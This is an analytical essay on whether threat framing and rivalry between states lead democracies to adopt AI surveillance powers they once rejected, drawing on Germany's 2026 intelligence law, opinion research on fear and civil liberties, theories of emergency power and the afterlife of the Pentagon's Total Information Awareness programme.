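# Security competition and the adoption of AI surveillance by democracies that once rejected it

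## The claim and the terms it uses

Democratic governments have several times refused a surveillance power and later adopted it or something close to it. In Britain, for example, a bill on access to communications data failed in 2013, and Parliament passed a successor in 2016. One common explanation is that after a terrorist attack, during an epidemic or when facing a hostile state, a government can present a measure as a necessary response, and the objections that once defeated it carry less weight. Presenting a measure this way is called threat framing.

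Security competition is rivalry in which states try to match or outdo each other's military, intelligence and technological power. Supporters of surveillance can argue from this rivalry that a country that rejects a tool falls behind the countries that use it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei saw no way for democracies to resist autocracies except by arming themselves with AI. He also called mass domestic surveillance an entirely illegitimate use of AI, and thought that safeguards against using intelligence services on a country's own people were already eroding in some democracies. Amodei heads Anthropic, an American AI company that has supplied models to defence agencies, so his case for arming democracies with AI also serves his business interests.

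The claim is that competition and danger lead democracies to accept monitoring they had previously refused. It combines several assertions, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

### What would have to be true

In November 2026 the German parliament passed a law that, among other things, gives the foreign intelligence service (BND) and the domestic one (BfV) a legal basis for analysing large datasets with AI and for matching images biometrically against material found online. *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026) reported a vote of 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions. In the debate, opponents brought up the Gestapo and the Stasi, two secret police forces that Germans still remember.

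A refusal here means a decision against a surveillance power, such as a legislature voting it down, a court striking it out, a minister withdrawing it or a company declining to supply it. Unease alone does not qualify. The memory of the Stasi made intelligence reform a sensitive subject in Germany, but that does not show that anyone had turned down a particular surveillance power. The power adopted later must also resemble the one refused. If it is narrower and has new controls, the refusal may have served as a bargaining position that helped to secure those limits.

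Ministers proposing surveillance nearly always invoke a threat, but it is harder to tell which one. In *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026), parliament's own account of the debates, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, names terrorism, extremism and foreign powers in a single sentence. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, spoke of constant hybrid attacks (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and hacking) and wanted the German services to become more competitive. When speakers said whom Germany should catch up with, they meant its partners, even though Warken's words sound like security competition. Dobrindt wanted equal footing with European services, and Konstantin von Notz of the opposition Greens wanted the BND on a par with its partner services, while rejecting Dobrindt's plans for intelligence work at home. Catching up with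 partners is a kind of matching but hardly rivalry, so it would be a mistake to attribute every appeal to "competitiveness" to fear of Russia or China.

Cause is the hardest part of the claim to establish. A threat can be real and prominently cited without being the reason a surveillance power passed. Three other explanations should be considered in each case: the technology may have become cheap enough to be worth having, the people who refused it may have lost office, or a company may have offered a finished product. Timing helps to separate these explanations. If the threat had existed for years and the governing party changed six months before the vote, the threat is a poor explanation. Comparison also helps, because a neighbour that faced the same threat and passed no such law is evidence that the threat was not a sufficient cause.

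A threat can also change how legislators work without deciding whether they act. The German lawyers Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) make this complaint in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* The title uses the German word for a historic turning point, which Chancellor Olaf Scholz applied to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They argue that the bill uses the sense of urgency behind that word as an excuse for not meeting many of the usual requirements for responsible state decision-making. They also find it hard to understand why the legislature restrains the two services differently, when in their view the domestic one should be controlled more strictly. Their reading of the bill cannot show why members voted as they did, but it points to an effect that a count of adopted powers would miss.

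The last question is whether the power outlasted the threat. Theories of emergency politics are meant to explain why crisis measures stay, but the fact that a measure stayed doesn't show why. Nobody may have bothered to repeal it, officials may have found other uses for it, or the danger may never have gone away. It is far too early to tell whether the German law will outlast the threat.

### From collecting to acting

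A surveillance system works in stages. An agency collects data by tapping a cable, demanding records from a company or buying them. It stores what it wants to keep, and analysts search the stored data. Finally, someone acts on the results: an analyst writes a report, an official adds a name to a watchlist, or the police make an arrest.

*Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), an advisory study by the US National Research Council, counts data as collected only once a government database stores it. Before that, equipment extracts messages or call records from a signal, and a filter picks out the items of interest. The study doesn't count these steps as collection because many people's traffic runs through the same fibre, so a machine has to scan everything that passes to pick out anything at all. The study also acknowledges a rival view, that capturing the data already violates privacy,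 whatever happens to the data afterwards.

*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 2021 European Court of Human Rights judgment on British interception, describes a similar sequence: interception and first retention, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and use of the results, including sharing them with other services. The judges held that the right to respect for private life applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the process continues, from a minor interference when a message is intercepted and discarded at once, to a larger one when it is stored, and a still larger one when an analyst reads it.

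Metadata is data about a communication without its content, such as who called whom, when and for how long. The record of a three-minute call to a pizza shop is metadata and the order is content, though the record and a telephone directory are enough to guess the order. Bulk collection means gathering records on a whole population or data stream instead of on named suspects. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this when it recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days at a time. The National Research Council defines bulk collection by the share of the stored data that concerns people who are not targets, rather than by the amount of data, and acknowledges that no precise threshold exists. Saving all email to and from one address found on a terrorist's phone is targeted collection, while saving all email of everyone who uses the same provider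 is bulk collection.

A warrant is a judge's authorisation for a particular search. The American constitution's Fourth Amendment requires that a warrant be based on probable cause and describe specifically the place to be searched and what the police may seize (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026). After a robbery in Virginia in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google hand over records of phones that had been near the scene. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that getting such records is a search even when they cover only a couple of hours (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The justices left open whether this warrant was valid.

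A query is a search of data already collected, for example for all calls made from one number after 2 July 2013. A purpose limit is a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another, like the rules that limit the FBI's reasons for searching intercepted foreign communications for Americans. Function creep is the spread of a system beyond the purpose that justified it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a July 2026 analysis from the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York law and policy institute that backs tighter rules, reports that the FBI ran such searches on people arrested during protests and on political donors. Those searches broke the rules, but function creep can also be lawful, as when a legislature adds new purposes to an old database one at a time.

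A sunset clause applies across the stages, because it ends a whole legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702, the American law behind those intercepted communications, lapsed this way in June 2026, but the programme continued under approvals a court had already given.

Legislatures and courts have usually placed the strictest check on collection. The clearest example is the warrant, which requires someone outside the investigation to give approval before the police get anything. After collection, the checks in American foreign intelligence work are mostly procedures, such as deleting unreviewed material after five years, hiding Americans' names in reports and recording search terms. Under Section 702, a special court approves those procedures but does not choose the targets. For the still larger collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order,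 the executive branch writes the rules and supervises itself. The European Court of Human Rights has pushed for more even protection across the stages, calling for "end-to-end safeguards". It found the British regime deficient, partly because nobody independent authorised the interception.

A check on one way of obtaining data does not cover the others. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, also from the Brennan Center, explains that American agencies maintain they need a warrant to compel a company to produce records, but not to buy similar records on the open market. The purchased data is usually called commercially available information and includes location data from ordinary phone apps.

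### What AI changes

For most of its history, surveillance was limited by a shortage of people to do the analysis. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, illustrates this with a private detective. A detective told to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective told to spy on someone plants a bug and reports what they said. Computers made the first job cheap long ago, but the second still needed somebody to listen. Schneier (2023) had already argued that AI would remove that limit. Even the agencies with the most data lacked the capacity to analyse it. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the agency wanted to collect everything but could not analyse so much in real time. He thinks money and policy,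 rather than technology, now decide how far surveillance goes.

The main change is that machines can now analyze material nobody has organized. Older software linked databases through something they shared, such as a name or a phone number. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work directly on reports, transcripts and posts, and can infer who wrote a text, or the writer's politics, from its substance and style. Just Security cites studies in which such models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some people in interviews from which identifying details had been removed. In MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US*, Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, a company that sells intelligence software, compared the models' work to that of a competent investigator. He has a commercial interest, but the studies are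 consistent with his comparison. Data that was harmless because nobody had time to analyze it is therefore no longer harmless. Amodei gives the example of a government recording every conversation on public streets, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States but until recently would have been nearly pointless. In remarks to CBS reported by Fortune (2026), he said of surveillance under current law that it "was just never useful before the era of AI."

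*The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report on tools that let intelligence officers search city footage in plain language, for instance for two men handing over a bag or a car that has driven past the same spot several times. An anonymous European official said that their country, also unnamed, uses the technology on its own cities. This is good evidence that at least one European government does so, but not of how many do. American police practice is easier to see. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments using AI to sort body-camera footage, jail calls, social media records and case files, and cites experts who say that reviewing hours of video now takes minutes. Accounts of intelligence agencies' use of AI rely mostly on inference. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November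 2026 study by the British campaign group Privacy International, draws on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, and qualifies its findings with "appear to" and "likely".

Low-cost analysis can be inaccurate. One study cited by Just Security found that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20% and 60%. Newer models may do better, but even their predictions about people can be impossible to check. If a system flags a man as dangerous and he never attacks anyone, nobody can say whether the system was wrong or something stopped him. Errors of this kind do not make AI monitoring less attractive to a government in a hurry, but they do bring more people under suspicion without cause.

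Falling costs, rather than a greater threat, could explain why a government adopts AI surveillance, since one that rejected a system as poor value can change its mind when the price drops. Falling costs also weaken limits that implicitly depended on human labour. For example, a rule that logs each search for a named American assumes that someone types the name, but a language model asked who is organising a protest can name a person without anyone having entered that name.

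### The questions for each case

Eight episodes, from American data mining after 2001 to the 2026 dispute over surveillance limits in military AI contracts, invite the same questions:

- What exactly did someone refuse, who refused it, and by what act?
- What changed before the power came back? Speeches are weak evidence here. Dates, budgets, votes and procurement records are better.
- Which threat did supporters name, and was it another state's power or was it terrorism, crime or disease?
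- Which limits survived into the final version, at which stage do they apply, and does anyone outside the agency enforce them?
- Did the power shrink, lapse or spread once the danger had passed, if it did pass?

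## What is known about threat, rivalry and support for surveillance

Theorists of emergency power disagree about who persuades a democracy to accept a power it once refused, and about whether it later gives up that power. Most of them were thinking of wars and terrorist attacks, which begin and end. Rivalry between states has no obvious end, which affects what each theory predicts.

### Theories of emergency power

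Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, someone with authority makes a "securitizing move" by presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state or the nation, and claiming the right to break normal rules in response. The issue becomes a security issue only if the relevant audience accepts the move. The danger need not be real. Under this theory, a rejected power should return when a speaker with enough authority convinces the audience that survival is at stake, and the exception should end when people go back to treating the issue as ordinary politics. Securitization is narrower than threat framing, since a minister can cite a danger without claiming that the nation might not survive it. The theory is hard to test, because a bill's passage doesn't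 prove that the audience accepted the threat, and for a secret programme it isn't clear who the audience is.

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, are more sympathetic to governments. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they treat security and liberty as goods that trade off against each other. When a threat grows, security becomes worth more, and a sensible government gives up some liberty to get it. They think courts and legislatures should defer to the executive during an emergency because it has more information and acts faster. They accept that the executive will make mistakes, but doubt that judges under the same pressure would make fewer.

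Posner and Vermeule also dispute the idea of a one-way ratchet, in which each emergency leaves some powers in place and liberty gradually shrinks. If voters, legislators and courts could move towards security when a threat appeared, they argue, something must stop them from moving back. Several American wartime restrictions ended with the war, and a ratchet that worked every time would have left little liberty by now. A power may also survive because people found it useful. Posner and Vermeule therefore predict that powers grow and shrink with the danger.

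In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, another American law professor, argued that politicians compete to look tough after each attack, and that the next attack adds another layer of repressive law. He proposed letting the president act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of Congress could extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. The longer an emergency lasted, the smaller the minority that could end it, so only a threat that nearly everyone still perceived could keep it going. South Africa's constitution has a mild version, which requires 60 percent of the National Assembly for any extension after the first. Ackerman's argument implies that legislatures will usually renew laws with ordinary sunset clauses, because renewal needs only a simple majority.

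A long rivalry is a problem for both accounts. Posner and Vermeule's model includes no point at which liberty should recover if the danger never recedes. Under Ackerman's rule, the power would probably lapse within a year while the rival was still as strong as ever, and supporters of the power would ask Congress to make it permanent law instead.

### Whether fear changes minds

All these theories assume that frightened people consent to more surveillance. The best-known early test is a telephone survey of 1,488 Americans that the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver ran between November 2001 and January 2002. *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (Michigan State University, 2002) reports that 84% of respondents were concerned about another terrorist attack, but 66% opposed government monitoring of telephone and email conversations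 and 77% opposed warrantless searches of suspected terrorists. However, 54% accepted a national identity card, and 71% wanted to make membership of a terrorist organisation a crime. Congress had already passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, in October 2001, evidently without needing majority support for each power.

In the same survey, Davis and Silver (2004) found in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but that the effect depended on trust in government. According to Davis's book *Negative Liberty*, respondents who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government chose the civil-liberties answer 67 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 percent for those who felt threatened and always trusted it. Among people with little trust in government, worry about another attack made little difference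 to their support for liberties. Black respondents were more protective of liberties than white or Latino respondents at every level of worry. Davis suggests that they may see two threats in a national crisis, the terrorists and the government.

A single survey cannot show that fear caused support for surveillance, because people who favour tough policing may both worry more about terrorism and value liberties less. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* pooled about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and found that terrorism is associated with slightly more conservative attitudes, slightly more hostility to outsiders and slightly more support for leaders. The association was stronger in studies that surveyed people only once and in studies from the United States and Israel, so the American findings after 2001 probably overstate the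 effect elsewhere.

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) examined people's willingness to give up rights during the pandemic. It used a weekly survey in 13 countries, with about 535,000 responses between March 2020 and January 2021, and a longer one-off survey of 13,352 people in seven countries. At the start, 77% of respondents on average said they would sacrifice some of their own rights during the crisis. The share was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan.

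To separate cause from correlation, they first used weekly COVID-19 deaths in each respondent's region, which affect how worried people are, and controlled for how strict local policy was at the time. A rise in worry of one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) increased the share willing to sacrifice their own rights by 10.5 percentage points and the share willing to relax privacy protections by 12.9 points.

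Alsan and colleagues also ran an experiment in six of the seven countries, in which a random half of respondents read how an unchecked epidemic grows and overwhelms hospitals. The same rise in worry now made people 16 points more willing to give up rights and 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app. Respondents were also asked how many lives, out of every 100 that would otherwise be lost, a policy of tracking everybody's phone would have to save before they supported it. The answer was about 55 without the extra information, and the experiment lowered it by about 14. This is strong evidence that a threat can make people consent to surveillance, though the threat was a disease that could kill the respondent's own family.

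Hostile states usually do less frightening things, such as stealing data or disabling a power station. In *Experimenting with Threat*, Snider, Hefetz and colleagues (2025) showed British participants news reports of cyberattacks or conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Across two randomised experiments, only attacks that killed people raised support for surveillance policies. The attackers in the reports were terrorists, so the result may not apply to states. If it does, the hybrid attacks that German ministers cited in 2026 would do little by themselves to raise public support for surveillance.

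### When the fear fades

In a model by Alsan and colleagues, a person gives up a particular liberty when the risk they perceive, *R*, exceeds a threshold, *c*, which varies by person and by liberty. A crisis raises *R*. If that is its only effect, support falls when the fear does, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But the crisis might also lower *c*, for instance because people get used to a measure and find it harmless. Support would then stay high after the danger had passed, a ratchet effect in public opinion. The pandemic surveys do not separate these two effects.

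Between March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry both declined, willingness to sacrifice rights fell modestly, by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. The link between worry and willingness stayed about as strong as before, which fits a change in *R* better than a change in *c*. Ten months is a short time to look for a ratchet, though.

After the 2005 London bombings, support for restricting core freedoms rose over the first weeks and then stayed at the higher level for the next three and a half months, according to a study described in *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived* (2022). The paper's own analysis of British survey data found that fear lasted up to 120 days after large attacks and about a month after small ones. When a parliament legislates within four months of a large attack, the public is therefore probably still afraid.

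Evidence on how attitudes changed over several years comes mainly from Davis, who re-interviewed some of the same Americans in 2003 and 2004. Of the 1,450 people in his first-wave analysis, 679 answered the second time and 349 the third. Opposition to wiretapping changed little, from 65% to 61% to 67%, while opposition to detaining foreign suspects indefinitely rose from 51% to 61%. In a review for the Independent Institute, the political scientist Bruce Russett describes a significant decline in willingness to trade liberty for security by November 2004, but most individual measures in Davis's tables shifted less than that suggests.

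Fear of another attack fell only from 85% to 80% in Davis's panel, so it is a poor test of what happens when a threat disappears. Changes in how threatened people felt did not predict changes in their views on liberties. Trust was a better predictor. People who trusted the government more at the outset were more willing to trade liberties away later, and those whose trust grew between the second and third waves became even more willing. But attacks do not automatically raise trust. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, found that much of the European evidence for a surge of trust came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris.

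### Naming a rival

Far less is known about whether naming a rival state has the same effect as naming terrorists or a virus. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) reports the closest experiment. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read that the risk of conflict with China was at its highest since the Cold War, and that China was spying on American citizens and could disrupt the electric grid. The survey randomly attributed this warning to a non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. Respondents then rated six restrictions on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of four.

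The messenger's politics made no significant difference overall, and the results by party were mixed. Among those who read the non-partisan version, average support was 4.7 for more frequent government inspection of social media content and 3.3 for letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security matters. Because every group read about the China threat, it is unclear whether the warning raised support for inspection.

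Polls on AI policy suggest that Americans care about the race but don't put it above everything else. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broad agreement with the White House's description of a competitive race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. These questions concern AI in general, and a person could want strict rules for companies but few for intelligence agencies. On surveillance, ITIF (2026), a Washington technology-policy think tank, found that 54% of Americans consider AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, and that 70% agree that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant breaches the Fourth Amendment.

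In a related study of military AI, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), researchers in Germany and Taiwan surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They expected people who saw more risk in AI to oppose its military use, but found that these people were more likely to support it. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think it dangerous to be without it. That is the logic of security competition, but the correlation could have other explanations.

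Warnings about how their own government could use surveillance can also reduce people's support for it. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, asked respondents in five countries about a state platform that combines citizens' data with sources such as security cameras and penalises people who break the law. Among the 2,462 participants in Russia, 70% of those who heard only this description approved, compared with 46% of those also told that the platform could identify people at an unauthorised protest. The added information also significantly reduced approval in Estonia, Germany and Turkey. In the United States, only 46% approved after hearing the general description alone, and the drop was not statistically significant. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports that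 41% of Americans approved of the protest-tracking version, including 33% of those under 30 and 51% of those over 60.

People may support surveillance even without an outside threat. In a later experiment, Karpa and Rochlitz (2026), in *Technology and Liberty*, had 3,165 Germans choose repeatedly between hypothetical surveillance systems that differed in whom they monitored and in their safeguards. People who felt deprived, or who believed that one side's gain is another's loss, were more willing to accept surveillance of everyone. Those who believed that effort should determine income wanted surveillance directed at immigrants and welfare recipients.

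### Which governments adopt AI surveillance

Public attitudes are a poor guide to which governments buy these systems. In a 2019 survey summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 67% of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. Adoption varies less between countries. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein searched public sources for facial recognition, smart-city sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. In his 2022 update, 97 countries had at least one of these, including 52 democracies.

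That count shows that being a democracy does not prevent a country from having the technology. It does not show that democracies are keener on surveillance, because open governments publish more contracts and the count includes a country whether it has one pilot project or a national network.

Feldstein names several possible drivers, including falling prices, security threats and purchases by other states. He quotes the political scientist Akın Ünver, who argues that when China sells cheap surveillance systems to one country, that country's rivals may turn to the same suppliers to catch up. This is security competition in the strict sense, though between neighbours. It remains a hypothesis, with no estimate of how often it happens. It also fits poorly with the idea that democracies are arming against China. The French city of Marseille planned a policing system with thousands of cameras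 from the Chinese company ZTE, and the Chinese firms Hikvision and Dahua held nearly 40 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras.

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied trade in facial recognition in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in imports of AI from the United States. In this evidence, governments buy the technology because they fear their own population rather than a foreign power. The imports also coincided with declines in the quality of political institutions, but causation could run in either direction, since a government that is already weakening its courts has more use for such tools.

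The causal evidence is firmer for China itself. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same four economists found that local unrest led to more government purchases of facial recognition, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. They used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest, to rule out some other explanations.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI simply favours autocracies. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an essay published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), they point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising despite one of the world's most elaborate surveillance systems, and that large protests against pandemic lockdowns grew in 2022 despite censorship. They allow that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Their evidence doesn't contradict the economists, because facial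 recognition can reduce protest in one city while grievances increase it across the country.

If monitoring its own population gives an autocracy only a limited advantage, a democracy loses little by declining to do the same, which weakens the argument that democracies must match autocracies. This reasoning does not extend to intelligence on foreign armies and spies, which the essay does not address. The essay argues that the danger is greatest in semi-democratic states, which can now buy off the shelf a surveillance capacity that took China decades to build.

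They also supply the mechanism for the ratchet that Posner and Vermeule asked for. Once a government has connected a facial recognition network to its national identity databases, removing it is difficult whoever holds power. Karpa calls this a technological ratchet and adds that nobody can un-collect data that agencies have already shared. Posner and Vermeule could reply that a legislature can still forbid the use of a system that remains in place, but someone would have to check that the ban was obeyed, which would be unnecessary if the system had been removed.

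### Rivalry as a reason for restraint

Cold War history does not fit easily with the claim that rivalry wears down limits on surveillance. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme against groups including the Black Panther Party and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation. According to Davis, the theory was that stopping the growth of such groups protected national security. After press reports in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, the Senate set up a committee of inquiry under Senator Frank Church. The committee found that American telegraph companies had been giving the NSA copies of international telegrams for decades.

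The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act followed in 1978. It created a special court and required the government to show probable cause that a target in the United States was a foreign power or its agent. Feldstein traces the Act to the use of electronic surveillance against civil rights activists, protesters and Native American organisations. The Senate passed its version by 95 votes to one while the Soviet Union was still a nuclear-armed adversary.

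Senator Frank Church said in 1975 that the United States needed to be able to intercept foreign communications, but warned that a government could turn the same equipment on its own citizens and leave them no privacy. His committee also used the country's Cold War rival as an argument for restraint, concluding in its 1975 report on CIA assassination plots that the United States "must not adopt the tactics of the enemy."

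Even so, the Cold War does not explain the 1978 Act, because surveillance expanded during most of the rivalry's first three decades. The change came in the 1970s, when the public learned of the abuses after Watergate and the Vietnam War had already damaged trust in government. This fits the surveys after 2001, in which fear had little effect on people who did not trust the authorities. Relations with Moscow were also calmer than they had been in the early 1960s. The rivalry did influence the content of the Act, which set a looser standard for surveillance of foreign spies than for an ordinary criminal warrant and left most interception abroad alone. Congress later loosened it further, notably with Section 702 in 2008.

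Experience of a rival's system seems to have a more direct effect. Alsan and colleagues found that South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were substantially less willing to give up rights in the pandemic. Germans born in the former communist East became less willing to do so than West Germans as the pandemic went on. The German evidence is mixed, however, because another study they cite found that support for some containment measures fell less among people who had lived in East Germany.

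Democracies today also define themselves against China. European supporters of limits on AI often cited Chinese practice, and the EU later banned police from using live facial recognition, with exceptions. The United States has restricted trade with Chinese companies partly because of China's surveillance of its Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. But such limits do not always apply to a democracy's own agencies. A 2024 American law bars data brokers from selling sensitive personal data to China and other adversaries, but not to American agencies.

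The contrast between democracies and China can also shrink quickly in a crisis. Alsan and colleagues recall that when China locked down whole cities early in 2020, American and European media widely described such measures as undesirable and politically impossible in a liberal democracy. Italy ordered a national lockdown that March, and France, Spain and Britain followed within weeks.

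## Two American programmes after 2001: Total Information Awareness and the phone records

On the morning after the attacks of 11 September 2001, John Poindexter, a retired admiral, telephoned Brian Sharkey, a friend who had worked with him on early-warning systems. According to *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*, they regretted never achieving "total information awareness" of terrorist planning and decided to press the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build it. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in Iran-Contra, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales. In January 2002 DARPA put him in charge of a new Information Awareness Office.

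Congress publicly debated Poindexter's Total Information Awareness project and voted to end it in 2003. By then the NSA had secretly begun to collect records of Americans' phone calls, but Congress held no public debate on that programme until 2013.

### What the Pentagon proposed

Terrorists preparing an attack leave traces in ordinary records when they apply for visas, rent cars and buy air tickets. Poindexter hoped that software could recognise the pattern before the attack came. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) lists the sources he had in mind, including arrests, driver's licences, credit transactions and education, medical and housing records. DARPA described the result as a "virtual, centralized, grand database", as quoted in *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigned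 against the project.

Published budgets for Total Information Awareness (TIA) ranged from $10 million to more than $200 million because the name covered both a single system and a family of projects. *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress from March 2003, separates the two. DARPA was spending $10 million that year to combine its tools into one prototype. All 16 projects in Poindexter's office cost $137.5 million that year and $317 million over three years, and the Pentagon requested another $169.2 million for 2004.

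Four of the projects show how the system would have worked. Genisys was to bring old and new databases together so that analysts could search them at once. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was to find connections between people, places and organisations in intelligence messages, police records and news reports. Human ID at a Distance was to recognise people by their face or their walk. Genoa and its successor, Genoa II, were to help analysts and officials reason about the results and choose a response. DARPA tested some tools on invented data. It tested others at an Army centre in Virginia on information about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully use.

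It was doubtful whether any of this could identify terrorists. The Congressional Research Service worked through an example with a million transactions, 5,000 of them by terrorists, and software that flagged 30% of both the terrorists and everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists, or one in 200. The Service called its assumptions optimistic, but a tool that flags the guilty and the innocent at the same rate does no better than choosing at random. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, investigators would have about 11,450 cases, and roughly one in eight would be a terrorist. But experts thought al-Qaeda probably had only hundreds of members in the country. With 500 terrorists and the same 1% false-alarm rate, the software would flag 150 terrorists and almost 10,000 innocent people. DARPA replied that it would check suspects in several stages before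 tagging anyone, which would help only if the later checks used different evidence.

### A refusal with an exception

The project became a national controversy in November 2002, after the *New York Times* reported on it. On 23 January 2003 the Senate passed an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. According to a statement from Wyden's office, the amendment gave the administration 60 days to report to Congress on its plans or lose the project's funding. The final law, *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, allowed 90 days. It also barred any agency from deploying the system, or transferring a component to another agency, unless Congress specifically authorised it. The restriction exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against foreigners.

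In May, Wyden (2003) warned the Senate in *Intelligence Authorization* that he would hold up any bill that undid these conditions. The Pentagon delivered its report that month and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July the press discovered that DARPA was also funding an online market for betting on events such as terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August.

The Senate's July text, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), would have barred every federal agency from spending money on research and development for the programme. An exception allowed agencies to deploy components abroad or against foreigners, but not to develop new ones.

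In September negotiators from both chambers agreed on section 8131, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It barred the use of money from "this or any other Act" for "the Terrorism Information Awareness Program", successor programmes, or components that DARPA had developed. The same sentence exempted a programme of "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". The description of that programme was in a classified annex, so the public could not tell what Congress had agreed to keep.

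Agencies could use the exempted tools only in military operations abroad and in foreign intelligence work conducted overseas or "wholly against non-United States citizens". The earlier versions had protected "United States persons", a legal term that includes permanent residents, but the final wording protected only citizens.

The House passed the bill on 24 September and the Senate followed the next day by 95 votes to none. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* quoted Wyden as saying, "The lights are out." Senators were voting on $368 billion of defence spending, so the result shows little about their opinion of the programme. The negotiators also closed Poindexter's office and let DARPA continue the work they considered harmless. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counted eight surviving projects, mostly translation and war games,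 for which the Pentagon had requested $51.2 million, about 30% of its request for the whole programme.

### Basketball and Topsail

Research on data mining continued elsewhere. In February 2004 Sniffen reported for the Associated Press that intelligence offices had taken over some of Poindexter's projects, including parts of Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery. Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million programme at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office inside NSA headquarters that paid for research for all the intelligence agencies. At least six of ARDA's contractors had worked for Poindexter. Steve Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who tracked intelligence agencies, said Congress's action looked "like a shell game".

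Two years later a reporter, Shane Harris, obtained documents that named the projects. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) describes two transfers to ARDA. The prototype meant to combine all the tools became "Basketball". A consulting firm, Hicks & Associates, had won a $19 million contract to build it under DARPA in late 2002. After Congress cut the funding, Sharkey, by then an executive at Hicks, told subcontractors by email that "a new sponsor has come forward". Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004, and a Pentagon document described it in the same words as the 2002 contract. Genoa II became "Topsail", under which SAIC, the defence contractor that owned Hicks, won $3.7 million in October 2005.

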